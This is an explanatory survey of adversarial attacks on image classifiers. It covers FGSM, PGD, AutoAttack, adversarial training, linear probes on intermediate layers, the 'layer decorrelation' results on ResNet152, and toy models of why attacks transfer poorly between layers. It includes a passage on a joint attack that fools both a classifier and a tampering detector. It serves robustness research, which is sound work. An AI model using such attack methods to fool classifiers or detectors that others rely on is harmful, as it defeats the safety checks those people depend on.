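# Intermediate-layer predictions of image classifiers and adversarial robustness

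## Adversarial attacks, intermediate-layer predictions and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to see, but it may cause a neural network to label a photograph of a dog as a car when it had labelled the original correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples for deep networks in 2013. Defences have improved since then, but classifiers using the best ones still mislabel roughly a quarter of small test photographs under attack.

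Researchers can train a small extra classifier on any layer of a network to predict the image's class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that these intermediate-layer predictions often stay correct after an attack has fooled the final output. They called this effect adversarial layer decorrelation. Whether it holds depends heavily on which layer the attacker targets. If it held under every attack, a network could use predictions from its earlier layers as a defense.

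### Classifiers, perturbations and the budget

An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values and gives out one score for each class. Inside, it is a chain of functions, which Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, write as

f(x) = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₂ ∘ g₁(x)

Each g is a layer. The first layer takes the image x as input, and each later layer takes the output of the one before it. The outputs of layer l are its activations, h_l(x). The last layer produces the class scores, or logits, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. ImageNet, with larger photographs and a thousand classes, is the harder test.

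The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image and must keep it within a perturbation budget ε. In the L-infinity norm, the usual choice, the budget caps the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The standard budget for the CIFAR datasets is 8/255. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image at once.

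Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a simple calculation why such small changes can matter. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·d. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by about 0.96, although each input moves by only about 0.031. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero on the sum, because its signs are unrelated to those of the weights and its contributions mostly cancel out.

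Researchers measure a classifier's robustness by its robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, and nobody can do it for a network of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right. The result depends on the attack as well as the network, and it is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

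### One-step and iterated attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class y of an image x. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

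Goodfellow and colleagues did this in one step, with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each pixel value shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only this sign and moves every value by the full budget ε. This takes little compute but is crude, because the gradient describes the loss only near x and may no longer be accurate after a step of size ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed for speed rather than for finding the closest possible adversarial example.

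Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π clips each pixel value back into its allowed range. Suppose the budget is 8/255, the step is 2/255 and a red value starts at 120. Four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so Π clips it back to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget and may run several times from different points.

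Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later work qualified this conjecture by showing that a fixed step size can stall the search and that the cross-entropy loss can fail to guide it, for reasons discussed below under gradient masking.

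An attack can aim for any wrong class (untargeted) or for one particular wrong class (targeted). Researchers usually test defences against untargeted attacks, which are harder to withstand.

### Reading a class from an earlier layer

To find out what class an image appears to belong to at layer l, researchers train a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool under that name. It is a single linear layer that maps activations to class scores:

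z_l = W_l h_l(x) + b_l

Training adjusts only the probe's weights W_l and offsets b_l. The network being probed, called the backbone, stays frozen, so the probe cannot change what it measures. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model.

They fitted probes throughout ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The probe misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block and 31% after the last, and the error fell almost continuously in between. Claims about robust layers need to account for this, because an attack can remove very little accuracy from an early layer whose probe is right on only 6% of clean images. A probe also shows only what a linear classifier can extract at that depth, and the later layers may use the same activations quite differently. Instead of probes, some networks have exits, which are small classifiers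 at intermediate points that usually train together with the backbone.

An attacker can also target a probe. If the loss uses the probe's scores z_l instead of the output's scores, PGD searches for an image that the probe at layer l misclassifies.

### Three questions about one layer

Calling a layer robust can mean that its prediction survives an attack on the output, that it survives an attack on that layer itself, or that no attack can fool all the layers at once.

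Let F_l be the set of perturbations within the budget that make the prediction at layer l wrong. An attack on the output finds one perturbation that makes the last layer's prediction wrong, and the experimenter checks whether that perturbation is also in F_l. An attack on layer l itself succeeds if F_l is not empty. An attack on every layer at once succeeds only if some perturbation is in every layer's set. A layer with an empty F_l is robust to every attack within the budget, but a correct prediction at layer l under the attack on the output is no evidence that F_l is empty.

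Two made-up networks, A and B, illustrate the difference. Each has three layers and two classes, dog and cat. Every layer passes three pixel values along unchanged, and the layers' predictions differ only in how they weight those values. An attack changes the three pixels by p, q and r, each between −8 and +8 in units of 1/255. The image shows a dog, and the margin at a layer is its dog score minus its cat score, so a negative margin means the layer's prediction is wrong. In network A, the margins are 5 + p at layer 1, 5 + q at layer 2 and 5 − p at the output. Network B differs only in its output margin, which is 5 − r.

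| Network and target of the attack | Pixel changes | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, output | p = +8 | 13 | 5 | −3 |
| A, layer 1 | p = −8 | −3 | 5 | 13 |
| A, layer 2 | q = −8 | 5 | −3 | 5 |
| A, as many layers as possible | p = +8, q = −8 | 13 | −3 | −3 |
| B, output | r = +8 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| B, layer 1 | p = −8 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| B, layer 2 | q = −8 | 5 | −3 | 5 |
| B, as many layers as possible | p = −8, q = −8, r = +8 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

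In both networks, layers 1 and 2 still predict correctly when the attack targets the output, but each predicts incorrectly when the attack targets that layer. The networks differ only under the joint attack, which makes all three predictions wrong at once in network B. This cannot happen in network A, because layer 1 errs only when p is strongly negative and the output errs only when p is strongly positive.

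That conflict would protect a self-ensemble, a classifier that combines the predictions of several layers of one network, only if it combines them with a suitable rule. In network A, a majority vote fails because the attacker needs to fool only two of the three layers. Averaging withstands the attack because the average of the three margins, (15 + q)/3, never drops below 7/3. Both rules fail in network B. Real self-ensembles may use more elaborate rules, such as CrossMax, which normalises the scores before picking a middle or k-th highest one, and an attacker has to account for the rule as well as the layers.

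### What the attacker knows

A transferred attack tests one classifier or layer with an adversarial example made against another. Testing an earlier layer with an image made to fool the output is one example. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and any defence, and can compute gradients through it. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks in 2017 kept 64% accuracy under transferred attacks and 46% under white-box PGD.

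An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of these defences had already faced some form of adaptive attack, and the new attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers. Much of the work went into choosing a consistent loss, one that reliably measures progress towards fooling the whole defence. The output's loss is not consistent for a majority vote in network B, because setting r to +8 maximises that loss but the vote still returns dog. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

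Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead an attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven depended on it. Some contained steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. Rounding can also mask gradients. If a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a large constant restores the gradient without changing the predicted class. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking: one-step attacks that beat iterated ones, gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based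 ones, and a success rate below 100% when the perturbation size is unlimited. A layer that seems robust to an attack aimed at it may only be masking its gradients.

### Standard tests and the standard defence

AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after finding that many papers had tested their defences with poorly tuned versions of PGD. Two of the four attacks are forms of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the gap between class scores by a second such gap, so that rescaling the logits cannot make the gradient vanish. A third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and the fourth, Square Attack,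 queries the model without using gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

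RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still treats RobustBench and AutoAttack as the accepted way to evaluate robustness. To keep the automatic test meaningful, Croce and colleagues restricted entry to classifiers with non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the prediction step. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's result. In April 2026, a standard undefended network was at the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The top entry had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. One entry, built on top of another network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% once testers added examples transferred from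 that underlying network, so AutoAttack can miss many successful attacks even on leaderboard entries. On CIFAR-100, the top entry had a robust accuracy of 42.67%.

Adversarial training, the defence behind most of those high scores, means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues stated it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

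For each training image, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on the perturbed images. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the resulting CIFAR-10 network in 2018, it classified 47% of the test images correctly, close to the 46% its developers had reported, while several other defences fell below 10%. Later versions improved by using larger networks and many millions of synthetic training images.

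The method lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on these images. The same comparison for CIFAR-100 covered only ten models, and the gap was 14 points.

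## A network attacked at its output and read at every layer

An attack within the standard budget can reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy at its output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan asked which class the earlier layers indicate for the same images. Their example was a photograph of a car, altered so that the network labels it a tortoise. Earlier research on visualising features suggested that networks build up an image in stages, from edges through textures to parts and whole objects. After the attack, the middle layers might have activations typical of a tortoise's shell and head, of a car's wheels and doors, or of neither class.

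### The attack on the output

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used ResNet152, a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned (trained a little further) on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear probe at each layer for one epoch (a single pass through the training images).

They then made 128 attacks against the network's output with a budget of 8/255, each aimed at a particular wrong class. At every layer, they recorded how often the probe was right and the average probability it gave to the true class and to the target class. Accuracy alone would not show whether an attack that stops a probe from predicting car has made the activations resemble those of a tortoise or only scrambled them.

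On clean images, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. On attacked images, their accuracy stayed close to the clean level through most of the network and fell sharply only at the last few layers, where the probability of the target class also rose. So at most depths, a linear classifier could still recognise the altered car as a car from its activations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that disagreement between layers could be used to detect tampering, or that earlier layers' predictions could be used to classify the image correctly despite it. They considered correct classification strictly harder than detection.

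### The attack on each layer in turn

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made 512 attacks against the probe at each of layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, numbered from input to output. The budget was again 8/255. After each attack, they read the predictions at all the other layers.

The results form a grid. If δᵢ(α) is the perturbation that an attack on layer α finds for image i, each entry in the grid is

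T(α, β) = share of images i for which the probe at layer β classifies xᵢ + δᵢ(α) correctly

When α and β are the same layer, T is that layer's accuracy under an attack aimed at it. When they differ, T measures how well one layer withstands an attack transferred from the other.

Accuracy fell to zero at all five attacked layers. With no correct predictions in 512 attacks, the true accuracy is very likely below 0.6%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the attacks moved each probe's prediction to a wrong class rather than only erasing information about the class.

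Accuracy at distant layers fell much less. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough split into early, middle and late layers, where attacks on one group mostly left the predictions of the other two correct. They call the errors at different layers "only partially correlated".

A perturbation made to fool layer 43 has to pass through layer 10, but it may leave the prediction there correct because the attack's loss does not reward changing it. Correct predictions after the attacked layer are more surprising. When layer 10 is attacked, layer 27 receives only what layer 10 passes on, and the attack has changed this enough to make the probe at layer 10 wrong on every image. If the probe at layer 27 is still right, the layers in between must have recovered the class from information in layer 10's activations that the probe there did not use.

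*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, restates both results for ResNet152 and CIFAR-10. Its abstract concludes that deep networks have "more robust internal representations by default than previously thought", but those representations are robust only to attacks aimed at other layers. The zeros in the grid mean that, for practically every test image, an attack aimed at any one of the five layers fools that layer within the perturbation budget. The experiment therefore measures how well attacks transfer between layers rather than how robust each layer is, and the paper's title is accurate only if "standard" means "aimed at the output".

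The same difference appeared in an earlier defence. *FACM* (2022) added modules that used a classifier's intermediate features to correct its output. These helped on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in a grey-box test, where the attacker knows the classifier but not the modules. When the attacker also knew the modules, they were effective only on MNIST, the easiest of the three datasets.

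The grid also doesn't show whether one perturbation could fool every layer at once, because each attack had a single target. The pattern fits both of the made-up networks in the previous section: A, where no perturbation fools all three layers, and B, where one does. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, which was built on layer decorrelation, relied on ResNet152 behaving more like network A. Zhang and colleagues later reduced that defence to low accuracy on both CIFAR datasets.

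### How much weight the numbers can bear

The early probes provide the weakest evidence because they are the least accurate on clean images. Suppose an early probe is right on 40% of clean images and 35% of attacked ones, while a later probe drops from 95% to 90%. Both fall by five points, but the early probe has lost one in eight of its correct predictions and the later one has lost one in nineteen. Some of the early probe's correct answers are also lucky guesses, which an attack aimed at the network's output is not especially likely to change. A fairer measure would be the share of images a probe classified correctly before the attack that it still classifies correctly afterwards.

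This problem affects the claim that early layers survive an attack on the output. It hardly affects the claim that late layers survive an attack on early ones, because the late probes start out accurate enough for a large drop to be possible. The late-layer results in the grid are therefore better evidence of decorrelation, although the attack on the output gets more attention.

If a probe is right on half of 128 images, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, and with 512 images it is about 4. These margins are too wide to rank neighbouring layers or to say exactly where the early group ends and the middle group begins, but they are too small to explain the difference between zero accuracy at the attacked layer and a mild drop at a distant one.

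A comparison with random noise would have been more useful than a larger sample. The graphs compare attacked images with clean ones, so they do not show whether an attack on the output lowers accuracy at layer 20 more than random noise of the same size would. If the attack lowered it much more, the layers would share some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, whereas equal drops would mean that the attack has no specific effect on that layer.

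The paper is also unclear about some details needed to repeat the experiment. It gives the budget and number of attacks for the two tests but not the algorithm or the number of steps. The main text describes a ResNet152 finetuned on CIFAR-10, while the caption of the full grid describes an ImageNet network on which only the linear heads were trained with CIFAR-10 images. If the caption is right, the "output" would be a linear probe on the last layer, and the attack on the output would be one more row of the grid. The late layers would also have learned to distinguish ImageNet's thousand classes rather than CIFAR-10's ten, which might change how easily an attack can exploit them.

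The grid covers one architecture and one dataset. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches and processes them with attention layers. They reported only the robustness of the combined prediction of all its layers, so its layers could overlap more or less than those of ResNet152.

### Similar patterns in other networks

Part of the pattern had appeared in 2020, in work with a different purpose. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, wanted to make attacks transfer better from one network to another. To understand why some attacks transferred badly, they measured what each attack did inside the network it was made on. They used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. At points throughout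 each network, they trained small auxiliary classifiers that estimated the probability that the activations came from an image of a given class. For a targeted attack, they defined the disruption at layer l as

disruption_l = p(target | h_l(x + δ)) − p(target | h_l(x))

Disruption is how much more the activations resemble the target class after the attack than before it. A disruption near 1 means that the activations were unlike the target class before the attack, and that the attack changed them so much that the auxiliary classifier confidently assigns them to that class.

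They averaged this over 5,000 adversarial examples for each attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice what is usual for CIFAR. An iterated attack on the output caused high disruption only in the last few layers. When an attack targeted one intermediate layer, the middle layers predicted the target class with a probability close to 100%, but disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers, and the network often did not predict the target.

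These results make it less likely that Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding depends on CIFAR-10 or on weak linear probes. The images were larger, there were a hundred times as many classes, and each auxiliary classifier had two convolutional layers, so it could detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. The results also suggest that the groups of layers are broad. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked one intermediate layer, disruption also rose at intermediate layers that the attack had not used. Including several layers and the output in the loss extended the disruption towards both ends of the network, which is a first sign that one perturbation can affect many depths together.

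Poupart, Kerboua and colleagues (2024) reported something similar in *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, a forum post published in June, two months before Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper. They used photographs of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable and classifiers built on CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with captions. Two annotators labelled the images with simple concepts (colours, shapes and backgrounds). The team then trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each concept, rather than for the class itself, at each layer of CLIP's image encoder.

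In one example, Poupart and colleagues attacked a photograph of a lemon with repeated FGSM steps until the classifier labelled it a tomato. At layer 11, the last in the encoder, the "ovaloid" probe's confidence gradually fell and the "sphere" probe's rose, consistent with the change of label. At layers 0 and 6, the sphere probe's output hardly changed. In another image, the probability of "sphere" rose from 0.35 at layer 4 to 0.8 at layer 8, then fell to 0 at layer 10. They suggested that such abrupt reversals might reveal an attack.

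The paper describes this analysis as qualitative and preliminary, and it covers only a handful of examples. The sphere was also a problematic concept to test, because the sphere probes worked better at later layers than at early ones. A steady reading at layer 0 may only mean that the probe there was poor at recognising spheres. Colour would have made a better test, because the probes for red and yellow worked about equally well at every layer. A lemon attacked to look like a tomato, for example, should lose "yellow" and gain "red". But the example with reported colour readings was a lemon attacked to look like a banana. Both fruits are yellow, so the yellow probe stayed constant at layers 0, 6 and 11, as expected, and the example could not show whether the early layers resist a change of colour.

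### Tests from 2025

Later experiments have repeated parts of the design. For *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) rebuilt Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, then switched to their code once they released it. Jabary tested eight versions of the network, trained with different combinations of noise, shuffled image resolutions and adversarial training. Each FGSM attack targeted one of seven layers between 20 and 52, and Jabary read the predictions at all seven. In the harder tests, the layers' combined prediction was consistently more accurate than the last layer's alone. This gives some independent support to the idea that the layers make different mistakes, but the support is limited because FGSM takes only one step, the experiment leaves out the early layers, and the network and dataset are the same as in the original. Jabary had planned to use two more datasets but didn't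 have enough graphics processors with 80 GB of memory, and warned that CIFAR-10 was too easy for the model to be representative.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests how attacks on earlier layers affect the output of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns general image features without labels. The attacks changed the features at a chosen layer without targeting a particular class. The researchers then checked how well classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) still worked with the last layer's features. The perturbations had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1% of the pixel range. Without an attack, classification accuracy was 96.3%.

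Attacks on the last layer did the most damage, as expected, because the classifier reads that layer. Attacks on the middle layers did the least, and the researchers left explaining this to future work. Poor transfer from the middle of the network to its end agrees with what Fort and Lakshminarayanan found in ResNet152. But attacks on the early layers, which are even further from the output, did more damage than attacks on the middle ones. In this transformer, how well an attack transfers between two layers probably depends on more than the distance between them.

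### Changes that a class probe does not register

Some studies trace adversarial errors to the early layers, which seems to contradict the claim that attacks only fool the last layer. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that clean and adversarial images produce substantially different activation distributions at every level of a network. It also reports that retraining only the early layers on adversarial examples made the network much less susceptible to attack, while retraining only the late layers did not make it robust.

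*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for vision transformers. It measured output accuracy after neutralising an attack's effects at chosen layers. Neutralising them at the first layer alone restored high accuracy. Neutralising them from the end of the network backwards left accuracy near zero until earlier layers were included.

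Both findings are compatible with correct predictions at the early layers. The output depends on the image only through the layers before it, so an attack that changes the output must change the activations at every layer, but a probe's prediction may stay the same. A linear probe for ten classes compares ten weighted sums of the activations, so its prediction depends on at most nine directions in a space that may have many thousands of dimensions. The attack can move the activations far in any direction perpendicular to these without changing the prediction. Removing the change at the first layer leaves nothing for later layers to amplify, so it protects the output whether or not a probe at the first layer would have been wrong.

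How quickly the change grows is a separate question, and Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured it without using class probes. For a clean image x and its altered version x′, they computed the average squared change in the D_k activations of layer k, and then the factor by which this change grew from one layer to the next:

d_k = ‖h_k(x′) − h_k(x)‖² / D_k

A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k

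They applied harmless transformations to the images to find the normal range of A_k at each step, a kind of baseline that the ResNet152 experiment lacks. Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and model, 87.5% of attacked images had an A_k above the normal range at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly transformed images. In an attacked image, the largest A_k made up 70% of the sum of all the factors on average.

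Yun and colleagues concluded that an attack's effects tend to grow abruptly at a few points rather than evenly through the network. This would fit a sudden failure in the last layers, but the 70% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because the measure adds growth factors, which actually multiply. If the change grows 20-fold at one step and doubles at each of four others, the large step accounts for 20 of a total of 28, or 71%, but the four small steps together still enlarge the change 16-fold. The figure also does not show where the large step occurs, which could be early in one network and at the end of another.

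## Why an attack on the output can miss the intermediate layers

An explanation of the ResNet152 results must account for both why attacks on the output mostly leave the earlier layers unaffected and why attacks on early layers mostly leave the later ones unaffected. Several of the proposed explanations account for only one of these findings.

### The attacker's loss ignores the other layers

In an attack on the output, the loss depends only on the final scores. Many perturbations may make those scores wrong, and the attack does not select for ones that also make the probe at layer 20 wrong.

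Attacks with a different loss support this explanation. Inkawhich and colleagues disrupted more layers by adding them to the loss. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang (2019) started from existing adversarial examples and increased the change they caused at one chosen layer, which made the examples more effective against other networks. The original attack had evidently left room for a larger change at that layer.

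But an attack can succeed against classifiers that its loss does not include. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They optimised a single perturbation to make networks assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. It worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks they had not used to optimise it. The loss alone therefore cannot explain why an attack on one layer of ResNet152 mostly fails to carry over to a distant layer.

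This comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different perturbation budgets. Gupta and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 or more. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.25 is about eight times the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255. Larger perturbations transfer more easily, so a fair comparison would need a budget of 8/255 in both experiments.

### A toy model with random gradients

An attack on the output does not target other layers because its loss is computed only from the output. Whether it also fools their predictions depends on whether the pixel changes that lower one layer's margin also lower another's. A toy model can illustrate this, although it does not describe any real network.

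An image has 3,072 pixel values, and each probe's margin responds to changes in them linearly:

Δm_l = Σᵢ g_{l,i} δᵢ

In this model, each gradient entry g_{l,i} is +g or −g with equal probability, independently for every pixel value and every probe. The linear part of the model has some support, since *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that a linear approximation correctly predicted how a network's logits respond to small adversarial perturbations.

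A direct attack on probe a moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of that probe's gradient, which lowers its margin by 3,072·g·ε. At an unrelated probe b, about half of these changes lower the margin and half raise it, so they mostly cancel. A sum of 3,072 random signs has a typical size of √3,072, or about 55. The margin at b therefore shifts by about 55·g·ε, or 1.8% of the shift from a direct attack, and is as likely to rise as to fall.

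For any two probes with linear margins, the transfer ratio is

R(a→b) = Σᵢ sign(g_{a,i}) · g_{b,i} / Σᵢ |g_{b,i}|

The ratio is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign at every pixel value, close to 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they have opposite signs everywhere. When all entries have the same size, R = 2p − 1, where p is the share of pixel values at which the signs agree. A ratio of 1.8% then means that the signs agree at 50.9% of pixel values.

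Now suppose the attacker adds up the margins of nine probes and lowers the sum. At each pixel value, the majority of the nine gradient signs determines which way to move. From the point of view of any one probe, its own sign matters only when the other eight split four against four. This happens with probability

C(8,4) / 2⁸ = 70/256 ≈ 27%

At the remaining pixel values, the other eight signs determine the direction, and the effects on this probe mostly cancel out. The joint attack therefore lowers each of the nine margins by only about 27% as much as a direct attack would. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of probes, with a budget of 8/255.

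| Target of the attack | Effect on each probe, relative to a direct attack | Budget at which a direct attack has this effect |
|---|---|---|
| A different probe | typically 1.8%, up or down | 0.14/255 |
| This probe alone | 100% | 8/255 |
| 3 probes, including this one | 50% | 4/255 |
| 5 probes, including this one | 37.5% | 3/255 |
| 9 probes, including this one | 27% | 2.2/255 |
| 25 probes, including this one | 16% | 1.3/255 |

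Random gradients therefore block transfer about 15 times better than they block a joint attack on nine probes. Adding probes weakens the joint attack slowly, because its effect on each probe shrinks only with the square root of the number of probes. Reducing that effect to 1.8% would take almost 2,000 probes. If the defense uses a majority vote of nine probes, the attacker can ignore four and achieve an effect of 37.5% on each of the other five.

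Whether 27% is enough depends on how fragile the probes are. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the last layer of an undefended ResNet152 lost its robust accuracy at a budget of around 3/255. If nine unrelated probes were all about that fragile, a joint attack at 8/255 would fool them only on the images that a direct attack can change at 2.2/255. Unrelated gradients would therefore give the network some protection, though much less than the transfer results suggest.

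The 1.8% shift could still change the class of images that a probe only just classifies correctly. If a direct attack has 20 times the effect needed to cancel an image's margin, 1.8% of that effect is 36% of the margin. Accuracy at distant layers can therefore drop mildly even when the gradients are completely unrelated.

### Assumptions that real networks break

Real gradients vary in size and are not random from pixel to pixel. If only 300 of the 3,072 values had any influence, the typical transfer ratio would rise from 1.8% to 5.8%. If the signs were constant across each 4-by-4 block of pixels and all three colours, there would be only 64 independent signs, and the ratio would be 12.5%.

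The layers of a network also share much of their computation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of layer 10's activations with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the pixel gradients of the margins at layers 10 and 27 are

∇m₁₀ = Jᵀ w₁₀ and ∇m₂₇ = Jᵀ u₂₇

Here w₁₀ and u₂₇ are the gradients of the first and second margins with respect to layer 10's activations. If the first ten layers respond much more strongly to some pixel patterns than to others, both margins' gradients with respect to the input will be weighted towards those patterns. The gradients for neighbouring layers should overlap most, because those layers share most of their computation and their probes use similar features. This fits the broad groups of layers in the ResNet152 grid. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same effect between separate networks, where attacks can transfer strongly between closely related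 architectures, which learn very similar features.

One result suggests that the overlap might be large. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan averaged the logits of all the layers, the combined prediction lost its robust accuracy at an attack budget of around 3/255, about the same as the last layer alone. In the toy model, averaging just nine layers would multiply the necessary budget by 3.7. Either the real gradients were far from random, or a few layers with large logits dominated the average, but we can't tell which from this result.

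Gradients may also conflict, which would help a defender. Yun and colleagues measured such a conflict in a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. Part of their detector reconstructs intermediate activations from those of the last layer and treats large errors as a sign of tampering. They compared the gradient for fooling the classifier with the gradient for keeping the reconstruction error low. The median cosine between them was −0.76, where −1 would mean opposite directions, and it was negative for 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images.

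A joint attack succeeded despite opposed gradients. Yun and colleagues ran PGD on a loss that combined misclassification with a low score from the full detector, which they had set to flag 5% of clean images. After the attack, only 21% to 23% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly were still classified correctly or flagged. Opposed gradients make each step a compromise, but the attacker can take many steps and needs only one perturbation that meets both goals.

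### Theories of transfer between models

Gupta and colleagues derived a result very similar to the 1/55 in the toy model. They considered two networks that compute the same function, where the second network's internal representation is a random rotation of the first's. An attacker adds a perturbation directly to the H activations of the first network, then adds the same perturbation to the second network's activations. The ratio of the two effects is the cosine of a random angle, and this cosine has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/H. With 3,072 activations, the typical size of the ratio is again 1/55, and the chance that it exceeds 10% in either direction is less than one in two million.

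An attack on the pixels, however, transfers perfectly between these two networks because they compute the same function. On this account, two classifiers share adversarial examples when they respond similarly to pixels, even if their activations differ. The probes at layers 10 and 43 may agree on most clean images, but the grid shows that they respond very differently to small pixel changes. This is plausible because their depths differ so much, and it may explain why an attack transfers more easily between two ResNet18 networks than between distant layers of one ResNet152.

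Adversarial training may reduce the differences. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that attacks on one adversarially trained classifier often transfer to others, even across architectures. They argue that such classifiers learn similar robust behaviour and so remain sensitive to similar perturbations. Attacks transferred weakly between a standard and a robust network of the same architecture.

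Their test is stricter than most because it uses a budget of 4/255. They warn that at the common budget of 16/255, a perturbation may simply damage the image enough to confuse many unrelated models. All their comparisons are between separate systems. If the layers of one adversarially trained backbone also became sensitive to the same perturbations, layer decorrelation would be weakest in the networks that are hardest to attack. The ResNet152 grid doesn't test this because that network had no adversarial training.

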